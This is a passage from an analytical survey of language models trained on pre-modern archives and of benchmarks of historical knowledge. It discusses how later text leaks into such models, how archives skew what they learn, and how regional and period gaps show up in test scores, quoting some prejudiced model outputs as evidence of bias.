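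Part of this rise comes from unfamiliar words. Kocur's largest Polish model needed only 0.73 bits per byte for the Polish phrase meaning "Second World War", because each word in the phrase was ordinary in 1900, but it needed 8.17 for "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police. A later event described in old words can therefore get a low score even when the model has no information about it.

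Kocur also ruled out the possibility that a historical model is worse at predicting text in general. The model needed 0.886 bits per byte for period terms and 3.947 for later ones. Bielik, a modern Polish model more than four times as large, needed 1.390 for period terms and 1.263 for later ones. A model that was merely weak would have done worse than Bielik on both sets. The result held for words such as "nylon" and "laser", which had not been used to filter the corpus.

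Low surprise doesn't mean a model can recall an event. The TypewriterLM team asked several historical models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and added correct information that was not in the question. Two smaller models are GPT-1900, trained on English text from before 1900, and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London text from 1800 to 1875.

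| Model | Parameters | Recalled, before cutoff | Recalled, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| talkie, base | 13 billion | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, conversational | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 7.24 billion | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900, conversational | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

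One version of talkie recalled twelve times as many events as the other. Both had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from post-training, probably because it taught the model to answer questions at all. The test also favours events that are famous today, because the team kept only those that a modern Gemini model could answer questions about. A strike that mattered in 1890 but is missing from Wikipedia's timelines would not be in the test.

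### How later text gets in

The low scores on later events in the table's last column are evidence against leakage only for models that can recall earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM scored zero on both, so its result doesn't show whether there was leakage. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, talkie's answers showed some knowledge of 0.9% of later events.

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They clearly state that the larger model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Their anachronism filter had missed some later text, which can enter the training data when an old book includes a modern editor's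 introduction or a text is catalogued under the wrong date.

TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, five years after its training cutoff. The team identified the likely source as *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. Harvard's catalogue can list a serial under its starting year, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

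Dropping all serials would close this route, but it would also remove the journals and official reports that follow a subject year by year. A strict cutoff can therefore make an archive less representative. Careless filters also remove genuine old text, which often contains names or dates that look modern. Kocur found the surname Stalin in the Polish press of 1914, a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968, and an encyclopedia in which OCR had turned 1289 into 1989. A separate cleaning step dropped lines with too few letters, which were about a tenth of all lines but held 52% of the digits. As a result, the training data contained fewer price lists and tables than the newspapers had printed.

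Talkie's developers also avoided OCR systems based on modern language models, because these had inserted modern facts into old pages. Avoiding them preserved the training data's cutoff date but produced worse text.

Ranke-4B, from a team at Zurich and Cologne, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In a forum exchange about the danger of leakage, DGoettlich, one of the developers, said the team dropped documents with doubtful dates, used the latest date when several were possible, and checked during training that the model learned facts from before the cutoff but none from after it (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

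Modern opinions that leak into a model are harder to detect than modern facts. The TypewriterLM team acknowledges that its model may contain social values from after 1913 that its tests would miss. Post-training can add more modern values. For talkie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers during one stage, and a later stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots, and the process may also soften a model's views.

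### General ability and the web twin

The TypewriterLM team also gave historical and modern base models standard multiple-choice tests. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
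|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

These scores are weak evidence about the merits of the archives. talkie has nearly twice as many parameters as TypewriterLM and was trained on almost five times as much text, which includes newspapers and patents and extends 17 years later. Any of these differences could explain its lead. The comparison doesn't include Ranke-4B.

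A historical model's low score on a modern test also partly reflects unfamiliar English. When the team had Claude rewrite some HellaSwag questions in old-fashioned prose, with biscuits at the hearth instead of cookies, TypewriterLM's accuracy on them rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

Levine and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page lists the same architecture and amount of training computation for both. The two models did similarly well at understanding language and handling numbers, but talkie did worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. The twin's training data differs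 from talkie's in period, subjects and text quality, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Traces of the archive in what models write

Kocur's Polish models show how the geography of a collection can affect a habit as small as spelling. Before 1918, Polish printers could spell a common word ending either *-cya* or *-cja*, and only *-cja* later became standard. In Kocur's corpus, *-cja* makes up 52% of cases in print from the Russian Empire, 24% in print from Austria-Hungary and 7% in print from the German Empire. Most of the scanned text comes from Austria-Hungary, so the figure for the whole corpus is 28%. If the Russian and Austro-Hungarian shares of the text were swapped, it would be about 42%.

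Given neutral openings, the largest model used *-cja* 27% of the time, close to the 33% in comparable passages that Kocur had kept out of training. The two modern Polish models used it at least 95% of the time. The historical model had therefore learned, at least roughly, the mixture of spellings in its archive. The margin of error for the 27% figure runs from 12% to 43%, which is too wide to tell whether a different balance of regions would have changed the model's spelling.

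A more speculative example is TypewriterLM's definition of a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive". Its definition of "gear" also referred to locomotives and railway cars. If its corpus had contained fewer engineering reports and more village stories, the model might have described a cartwheel instead. But the team tried only nine words with a single prompt, and another wording might have produced a different definition.

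A model's answers don't necessarily reveal the gaps in its training texts. When Kocur asked a model what year the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that had killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. Kocur created these gaps deliberately by choosing a cutoff date. A model might fill regional gaps in the same way, as chatbots did when they explained an Angolan word using Brazilian sources, but none of these teams tested that.

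### Race, gender and empire

Systematic measurements of historical models' answers to social questions are rare, although screenshots of offensive answers are common. For an experiment with human participants, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) turned twelve survey questions into unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, interracial marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office and the death penalty. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. The researchers sampled 25 completions of each sentence and took the most common judgment as the model's position.

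talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", for example, on the ground that racial differences were hostile to harmony. But the researchers had chosen contested subjects on purpose, and GPT-5.5 gave no clear position in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they made it choose a side. The ten disagreements therefore show that the models can differ sharply, but they don't measure how often the two would disagree in ordinary use.

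They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls, which date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s. The verdicts matched the majority opinion on five of eight questions. Coin flips would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that talkie represents public opinion. The polls were also taken after talkie's training text was written, and Americans may have changed their minds in between.

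To measure how often prejudice appears without prompting, Kocur had the largest Polish model continue 2,577 neutral passages. Of the continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That would be about one in 85 of all continuations, but the top of the margin of error is seven times the bottom. Using five modern language models as judges did not help, because the highest rate they produced was more than six times the lowest.

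Prompts that name a group give a much darker impression. After an opening about "the Jewish question in Galicia", Kocur's middle-sized model produced the antisemitic stereotype of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model invented population statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. Farr and two co-authors published two answers from talkie. In one, it refused to let a Black professor teach its child, and in the other, it called women intellectually inferior to men. These examples prove that the models can write such things, but a single answer to a leading prompt doesn't show how often they do.

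None of these teams systematically measured opinions about empire or party politics.

### Whose past the models represent

Writing for Active History in July 2026, Farr, a doctoral student in computer science, and Jacob Polay and Jessica Jack, doctoral students in history, objected to talkie. They argued that published English from before 1931 came largely from white, male and elite writers, and that digitization narrowed the selection further. The resulting chatbot speaks confidently for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". Historians have spent decades recovering other experiences by reading colonial ledgers against the grain and collecting oral traditions, but users of a chatbot get no hint that such work is necessary.

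Farr had met two of talkie's makers five months before its release. She reports that she asked what the corpus would include and how they would acknowledge its gaps, and found only vague interest. She and her co-authors want the team to publish its sources and to design future models with archivists and historians. talkie's makers later added a filter that hides flagged answers behind a "Show it anyway" button. The critics would prefer a warning that the content is incomplete and offers, at best, a narrow view of the past.

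The claim about who wrote the corpus is plausible, but nobody outside the team can check it until the sources are public. TypewriterLM's corpus is open, so counting its authors by sex and occupation would be a useful start. A broader archive might not have made talkie's answers less bigoted. Many people who never published may have shared the prejudices of those who did, and adding their letters could reinforce some of talkie's views while contradicting others. It is clearer that a single point of view hides disagreement. A user who asks whether women should have careers ought to learn that people in 1930 argued about it.

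How much this matters depends on the developers' aims. Levine and colleagues want to test whether a model can anticipate later events or rediscover inventions such as the helicopter. They also want to know how much of what researchers believe about language models is true only of models trained on the web. In one experiment, models trained on pre-1931 text learned to write very simple computer programs from a few examples. This research doesn't require a fair sample of the people of 1930, but a chatbot advertised as "an LM from 1930" does. The developers warn that their model, talkie, reflects the values of its sources and may offend. They list adding more languages as a priority, partly to include more varied perspectives. They used English because they could check it themselves, and stopped at 1930 because of copyright.

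Representativeness is central to Ranke-4B because Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, hope to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back to periods before opinion polls. They also relay a warning from Ahmad, a speaker at their workshop, that such models are "never neutral reconstructions of the past" because what survived, what libraries digitized and which languages dominate all shape them. They write that their models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than modern models do when prompted, but they give no figures in the article.

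The TypewriterLM team describes its model as "one possible 1913 worldview". The team acknowledges that the corpus leans towards the United States and Britain and leaves out the rest of the English-speaking world. It also acknowledges that the mix of sources is very uneven, and it did not study the effects of this.

### Asking a modern model to speak for the past

One reason to build a historical model is that a modern one may be unable to adopt an earlier viewpoint on request, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens argued in their 2025 paper on anachronism. Examples of period prose in the prompt did not make a modern model write in a convincing period style. Fine-tuning on old text produced passages that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real ones. The researchers tentatively concluded that pretraining on period text might be necessary.

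A model cannot set aside what it has learned. Göttlich and colleagues compare it to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot forget the war that followed. Yakura and colleagues cite research in which models told to ignore everything after a certain date failed to do so especially often when the later knowledge was only indirectly relevant to the question.

Similarly, in Kocur's spelling test, the two modern Polish models used the modern ending at least 96% of the time, even when told that they were continuing a newspaper from 1905 in the spelling of the time. Four sample passages without any modern endings lowered their rates to 45% and 77%, and lowered the largest historical model's rate to 3%. Both modern models are fairly small and were not trained to follow instructions, so current chatbots may well do better.

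In September 2026 Underwood and colleagues published Chronologic, which tests this on 866 questions. They took the correct answers from 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, avoiding famous authors whose work models might have memorized. In most questions, the model must fill a gap in a passage, write a short passage or line of dialogue, or state or work out facts. Each question comes with a description of the viewpoint the model should adopt. In one, the model must answer as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have in 1922 when asked how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced it. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial report that credits Macaulay.

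For models whose probabilities are accessible, the researchers check whether the authentic answer is more probable than the wrong ones. On this test, talkie did best. Comparing it with its twin trained on web text is informative because the two models differ only in their training text.

| Base model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's web twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
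| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Training on old text clearly made models assign higher probability to authentic old answers. Some of this advantage comes from style, since a modern model may assign higher probability to a wrong answer because it sounds more modern.

The other method lets models write freely. For simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the authentic one, without knowing which is which. For questions where answers can be partly right, Claude Sonnet 5 makes a series of choices between pairs of answers. A Bradley-Terry model, which works like a chess rating, then gives each answer a strength *s* such that

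probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ))

The researchers convert these strengths into a score that averages 90 for authentic answers. A separate program estimates when a passage was written. The last column below shows its average error in years, and a positive number means its estimates were too recent.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge | Error in years |
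|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

Leading models now beat talkie by a wide margin when they can write freely, so the 2025 conclusion needs revising. They have far more parameters and much better post-training, and the newest ones reason before they answer. Memorization is unlikely to explain their lead, because when the researchers removed names from 60 passages and asked four modern models to restore them, the models got none right. Claude models were not scored because they were the judges.

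Models are still weakest at writing period prose. Underwood and colleagues found that the best models exaggerate whatever sets the past apart from the present. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels would not, and women become improbably pious. A chatbot asked what Victorians thought may likewise get the facts and vocabulary right and still give a caricature. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text made its prose much harder to distinguish from authentic writing, but its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

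The described viewpoint matters, since GPT-5.4's score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers attached the wrong descriptions to the questions. They deliberately included books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. But their main results group the questions by task, so they don't show whether models' answers are less accurate for an Indian nationalist than for a British official. Regrouping the existing answers by author would test this with little extra work, though all the sources are published writing and still favour the elite.

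### A comparison nobody here has made

None of these projects compares a model trained on a balanced archive with one trained on an unbalanced archive of the same size. Without that comparison, a historical model can show that its training texts affect its output, but not how much of the effect comes from uneven scanning. A model trained on print from 1913, for example, could produce prejudiced text even if the archive were perfectly balanced, because the print of that year contained plenty of prejudice.

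Victorian newspapers would suit such an experiment because the press directories describe the full range of papers. Researchers could train one model on papers in the proportions that libraries scanned and another on papers in the proportions that publishers printed, keeping the years, the number of tokens and the OCR quality the same. They would need to train each model several times from different random starting points. Kocur trained each Polish model only once and so could not tell how much results vary by chance.

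Small models would make this affordable, since Kocur trained all three for about $104 on a single rented graphics card. A model with 349 million parameters is probably too weak to give sensible advice about a tax or a famine. But researchers could still compare the probabilities each model assigns to opposing statements about Irish Home Rule or the eight-hour day. The 10-point Liberal surplus in the scanned British press might be too small to produce a visible difference, so a first experiment could exaggerate it by training one model only on Liberal papers and the other only on Conservative ones.

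## Tests of historical knowledge by region, period and language

Chatbot makers usually keep their training data secret, but researchers can still ask a model thousands of history questions and sort its mistakes by region, period and language. The mistakes show where the model's knowledge is weak, but not why. Libraries may never have scanned the relevant papers, the modern web may contain little about the subject, or historians may know little about it themselves.

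### The HiST-LLM benchmark

The broadest test uses the Seshat Global History Databank, which the complexity scientist Peter Turchin and collaborators have been building since 2011. Research assistants read scholarly publications and record whether each of more than 600 past societies had features such as writing, courts, shields or a hereditary elite. Every entry has an explanation and at least one reference. Most entries concern farming societies between about 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned about 36,000 entries into multiple-choice questions and tested seven models on them in August 2024 for *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*.

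Each question is about a characteristic of a society in a given period and has four possible answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is sparse or missing, but indirect evidence suggests the characteristic was present or absent. One question is whether the Indian state of Magadha had battle axes between 450 and 605 CE. The databank's answer is "inferred present", because a Chinese traveller described soldiers with such axes in northern India in the seventh century.

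The correct answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, so a model could get 47% right by always choosing it. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄) / 4

Here *r*₁ is the share of "present" questions the model answers correctly, *r*₂ is the share for "absent" questions, and *r*₃ and *r*₄ are the shares for the two "inferred" answers. A model that always answers "present" scores 25%, the same as random guessing.

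The seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model) and 46.0% (GPT-4-Turbo). When the only categories were present and absent, they scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4-Turbo had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history. The best model's plain accuracy in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* listing is 53.2%, and two of the seven models score lower than they would have by always answering "present".

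No historians took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores somewhat. As printed in the study's appendix, the prompt's general instructions use the letter B for "absent", but each question uses B for "inferred present". The prompt's worked examples use the questions' lettering, so most models probably did too. Still, comparisons between periods or regions are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

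### Why early periods scored higher

Models did better on the distant past than on recent centuries. The table shows balanced accuracy for a selection of periods.

| Period | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of seven models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 45.1% | 349 |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 53.5% | 45.0% | 464 |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 52.5% | 42.6% | 1,830 |
| 1–500 CE | 45.5% | 40.4% | 3,570 |
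| 1000–1500 CE | 43.8% | 38.5% | 7,343 |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 35.7% | 6,604 |

If models simply did better on periods with more scanned text, their scores would be higher for later periods. No written records exist from 7000 BCE, so all of a model's information about that time comes from modern scholarship, mostly archaeology. Printed books, newspapers and vast government archives survive from the centuries after 1500.

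The early questions may just be easier to guess. One is whether a society of 7800 to 7200 BCE had any written fiction. The databank's answer is no, and its only explanation is that cities appeared thousands of years later. A model could work out the answer without knowing anything about the society.

Balanced accuracy doesn't remove this advantage. In an example with invented numbers, a model answers using only a society's date. For 7000 BCE, it answers "absent" to anything that requires cities, writing or metal, and "present" to everything else. It gets 80% of the "absent" questions and 60% of the "present" ones right but never gives either "inferred" answer, so its score is (60 + 80 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 35%. The date helps much less for a society in 1700 CE, which could have had almost any of these things. If the model gets half of the "present" and half of the "absent" questions right, it scores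 25%. Guessing from the date alone could produce a ten-point gap, about as large as the real one.

The Stanford AIMS Lab has released the models' answers to individual questions, so anyone could check whether the early advantage comes mainly from "absent" questions. A stricter check would be to ask every question again with the society's name removed. Any marks the models gained only when the name was included would reflect knowledge of the particular society.

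The mix of places also changes over time. Some small societies may appear in the databank only in recent centuries, when outsiders began to describe them. For example, a sample question about the Chuuk Islands in Micronesia covers 1775 to 1886. If models know little about such places, scores will fall in recent periods even if the date itself has no effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy also fell within the Basin of Mexico alone between 5000 and 1000 BCE, although the number of questions stayed about the same.

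Hauser and colleagues suggest that models do well with the limited knowledge available about early societies and worse with the complexity of later ones. This explanation doesn't rule out guessing. Far more is known about the eighteenth century than about the Neolithic, so a model could know more facts about the later period and still answer a smaller share of the questions correctly. The scores measure how much of the existing scholarship a model has absorbed, so they are a poor guide to how much it knows in total.

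### Continents and smaller areas

Regional differences were modest:

| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of seven models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 42.1% | 2,178 |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 40.7% | 8,140 |
| North America | 46.3% | 40.4% | 1,915 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 39.5% | 8,525 |
| East and Southeast Asia | 44.7% | 39.4% | 8,432 |
| Europe | 44.4% | 38.9% | 4,828 |
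| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 36.5% | 1,547 |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 35.5% | 1,012 |

The stronger models scored lowest on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, as one would expect if models know less about regions with less text. Europe's rank of sixth out of eight is harder to explain, because its libraries have scanned far more than most. In Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, Turchin says models are much more limited when judging past societies, "especially those located outside North America and Western Europe". The regional scores give little support to this claim, since the average was 38.1% for Latium, the area around Rome, and 43.5% for Susiana, in south-western Iran.

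The result for sub-Saharan Africa depends heavily on one place. Seshat samples 35 areas of the world, only two of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and 84% of the region's questions concern the inland delta of the Niger. GPT-4-Turbo scored 44.4% on those questions but only 25.2% on questions about the Ghanaian coast, no better than guessing, while GPT-4o scored 39.2% on the coast. For GPT-3.5, a weaker model, sub-Saharan Africa was the second-best region. The region's low rank may therefore not hold for a different sample of African societies.

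The pattern is clearer among the 35 smaller areas. Ten of the twelve areas with fewer than 300 questions averaged below 36%, compared with only one of the other 23. The low scorers include the Kapuas basin in Borneo (29.5%), the Chuuk Islands (31.1%) and the hills of southern China (31.7%). They also include Siberia's Lena valley, which the study counts as part of Europe, and the Finger Lakes in New York State, so being in a rich, well-scanned country evidently does not ensure a high score.

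This fits the idea that models know less about societies that scholars have written less about, and suggests that averages for whole continents hide most of the effect. The evidence is indirect. Small samples make the scores less certain, many of these questions may concern recent centuries, and the number of questions partly reflects which societies the Seshat team chose to cover.

The answer key is also skewed, because the research assistants worked mostly from publications in English. Models trained mainly on English may do well on Latin America partly because the test leaves out much of what appears only in Spanish or Portuguese. Hauser and colleagues expect the test to become harder for Latin America, China, Japan, Egypt and the Middle East as they add sources in other languages.

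Accuracy varied about as much by subject as by region. The models averaged 43.4% on questions about social complexity, such as layers of administration, but 36.0% on questions about discrimination, such as whether women could hold official posts. States recorded their own offices more often than they recorded who was excluded from them, which might explain the difference. But the discrimination questions may also be harder, since they often require judging how a rule worked in practice.

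### Newer models

The seven models from 2024 are now out of date. The Complexity Science Hub reported that the team hoped to test newer ones such as OpenAI's o3, but the Stanford listing contains only the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, also found that, on historical tasks, nobody had systematically compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Whether HiST-LLM's regional pattern persists in current models is therefore unknown.

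Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, offer more recent evidence about regions, though little of it concerns the distant past. They tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Their main measure, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's items that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct items that the model gives:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

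If the correct list has five items and a model gives six, three of them right, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.55. GPT-5.4 did best without extended reasoning, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons first, reached 60.7%.

Models did best on content from North and South America and worst on content from Africa and Asia. About 78% of the test's questions are about the United States, leaving roughly 2,000 for the rest of the world. Most of the test's questions cover 2000 to 2024, and the largest categories are sport, entertainment, politics and films. Gaps in the scanning of old newspapers have hardly any bearing on such questions.

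Every answer in the test comes from a Wikipedia table, so the facts about African subjects were freely available online. Models still did worse on them, probably because fewer other pages repeat those facts, which makes them harder to learn. The contents of the modern web can therefore produce a regional gap even if gaps in archives don't contribute to it.

### China's imperial examinations

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a single subject in much greater depth. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for more than 1,300 years. Some test the meaning of a term or facts, such as how the Qing dynasty searched candidates to stop cheating. Others require an argument from evidence, or an essay written as a candidate of the time, who had to avoid writing an emperor's name. The historians drew up 10,891 marking criteria,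 about 27 per question, and deducted marks for errors such as invented sources.

About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test, so its scores, unlike HiST-LLM's, can be compared with those of specialists. Working from memory, the historians averaged 29.3 out of 100, and the best models averaged about 34. A low score from memory therefore doesn't show that a model knows less than a specialist. With access to reference works, the historians averaged 60.7. Their advantage came from finding and using sources, and it was largest on terms and facts.

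The comparison with historians includes the essays, at which models excel. Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model, scored 87.1 on the essays, but no model scored above 28.1 on the other three kinds of question with the standard prompt. Models did worst on the criteria that required them to bring together different scholars' views, and none met more than about 23% of these. A user could therefore get a fluent account with no sign that historians disagree, which matters most for contested events.

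Chinese models mostly did well. GLM-4.6 scored 24.3 and Kimi K2 22.8, compared with 10.8 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that Chinese training text is important. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, more than most of the Chinese models, so other factors clearly matter. One was the wording of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0 with the standard prompt and 26.0 when asked to analyse what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 graded every answer, including its own.

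The scores by dynasty come closest to a comparison of well and poorly documented subjects. The strongest models scored above 30 on major dynasties such as the Tang, Song and Ming, but scores often dropped sharply for the Liao and Jin, which left fewer texts. Where few texts survive, scanning could not close the gap. Gao and colleagues compare the historians with the models only by type of question, so there are no historians' scores by dynasty to help show whether the Liao and Jin questions were simply harder.

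### Reading benchmarks as sources

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), the historian Daniel Hutchinson examines five such tests as historians examine documents, asking how each one came about and what conclusions it can support. Hutchinson finds that scores fall sharply when the test questions are no longer in the training data, when the subject shifts from Western to global history, or when models have to write an answer instead of choosing one.

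When a model scores differently on two tests, the cause is hard to identify because the tests differ in several ways at once. GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on school history and 46.0% on HiST-LLM. The gap could reflect HiST-LLM's global coverage, but its questions are also at graduate level and require models to distinguish evidence from inference. Within HiST-LLM, where the format stays the same, models showed no advantage on questions about Europe.

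Hutchinson's paper, submitted in November 2025, also concludes that historical reasoning remains beyond frontier models, which now looks too strong. GPT-6 Astra scored above the average for authentic answers on Chronologic's knowledge questions. But those questions come from published English texts, so the score gives no reason to expect equally good answers about the Chuuk Islands.

None of these tests measures how much of the material on each subject libraries have scanned. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) suggests how one might include such a measure. It asks four models ten questions about each of 300 writing systems. It also estimates a chain of effects from imperial intervention in a script, through its number of speakers, to the amount of web text written in it, and checks the results against national income and development. In a similar analysis, researchers could include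 the share of each region's newspapers that libraries have scanned and test whether it predicts accuracy among regions with equal amounts of web text.

### The language of the question

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it can't recall the fact in the language of the question. Asking the same question in several languages helps distinguish the two causes. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* reports such a test, in which researchers translated multiple-choice questions on Lithuanian and general history into Baltic and Nordic languages, English, Ukrainian and Arabic.

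GPT-4o outperformed the other models in every language group and did slightly better in Baltic and Nordic languages than in the rest. Several smaller models struggled with questions about Lithuanian history when asked in Baltic languages but did better in Nordic and other languages, so Lithuanian may be one of the worse languages for asking them about Lithuania. These models had learned at least some of the facts, since they could retrieve more of them in other languages. Scanning more Lithuanian newspapers could help by improving the models' grasp of the language, even if the newspapers contained none of the tested facts.

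Models further trained on Nordic languages did no better than general multilingual ones, so text from culturally related neighbours did not substitute for text in Baltic languages. The larger open models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, performed well overall but were also weaker in Baltic languages. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so current chatbots may do better.

Plentiful digitized text in a language doesn't guarantee good answers. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) introduces a test based on Poland's school-leaving history exam. It cites an earlier benchmark by Chartier and colleagues in which models did worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including French content. A shortage of scans is an unlikely explanation for the French result, because French is the second-largest language among the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus. There may instead be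 far more modern English text about British and American history. The Polish test uses open-ended questions and compares models with human candidates, and this comparison makes it easier to tell whether a question is hard for everyone.

Multilingual tests can also share the imbalance they are meant to measure. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) draws its questions from a database of historical events in several languages. Models' scores varied substantially between languages, but English supplied the most events, and the paper warns that the database may underrepresent marginalized regions and indigenous cultures. If an event is missing from both the training text and the test, the scores will not reflect the model's ignorance of it.

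*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language of the prompt made little difference when models scored the strength of state and society over the history of five countries. The paper takes this as a sign that the dominance of English and Western training text had little effect on the scores, but that inference is weak. The models often reasoned in English even when prompted in another language, so they may have drawn on the same English-language accounts every time. In that case, we would expect a model that depends heavily on English sources to give stable scores across languages.

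### Whether retrieval closes the gaps

All of these scores depend at least partly on what models retain from training, but current models can also search for and read documents. Willison (2025) pointed out this difference after critics misread an academic's account of using models for research. In every case in that account, the model had been given the original documents and did not have to recall them.

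RISE, a service at the University of Basel, tests language models on historical documents. Models do very well at correcting the text of an eighteenth-century English newspaper, where the five best results are all above 98.5 out of 100. Extracting bibliographic details from scanned pages is harder, and the best results, from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in late 2026, are just under 83. Results can also vary a lot between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.7 in one run of the bibliographic test and 31.6 in another during the same week, perhaps because the settings differed.

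How much retrieval helps depends mainly on whether the right document is there to find. Three experiments illustrate this, although they used different models and questions:

| Test | What the model could consult | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ListQA | The Wikipedia page containing the answer | Scores rose by 34 to 65 points |
| HistBench | The web, scans and archives, through specialised tools | 28.5%, compared with 18.6% for the same model with ordinary search |
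| Imperial examinations | Passages from Chinese Wikipedia | No consistent gain |

In ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave each model the page that the question's author had used. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% from memory to 84.7% with the page. Gemma 4 31B, which did much worse from memory, rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. Ministral 3 3B, a very small model, rose only from 3.3% to 37.6%, so weak models can have trouble using a page even when given the right one. These gains are a best case, because no real search engine always finds the right page.

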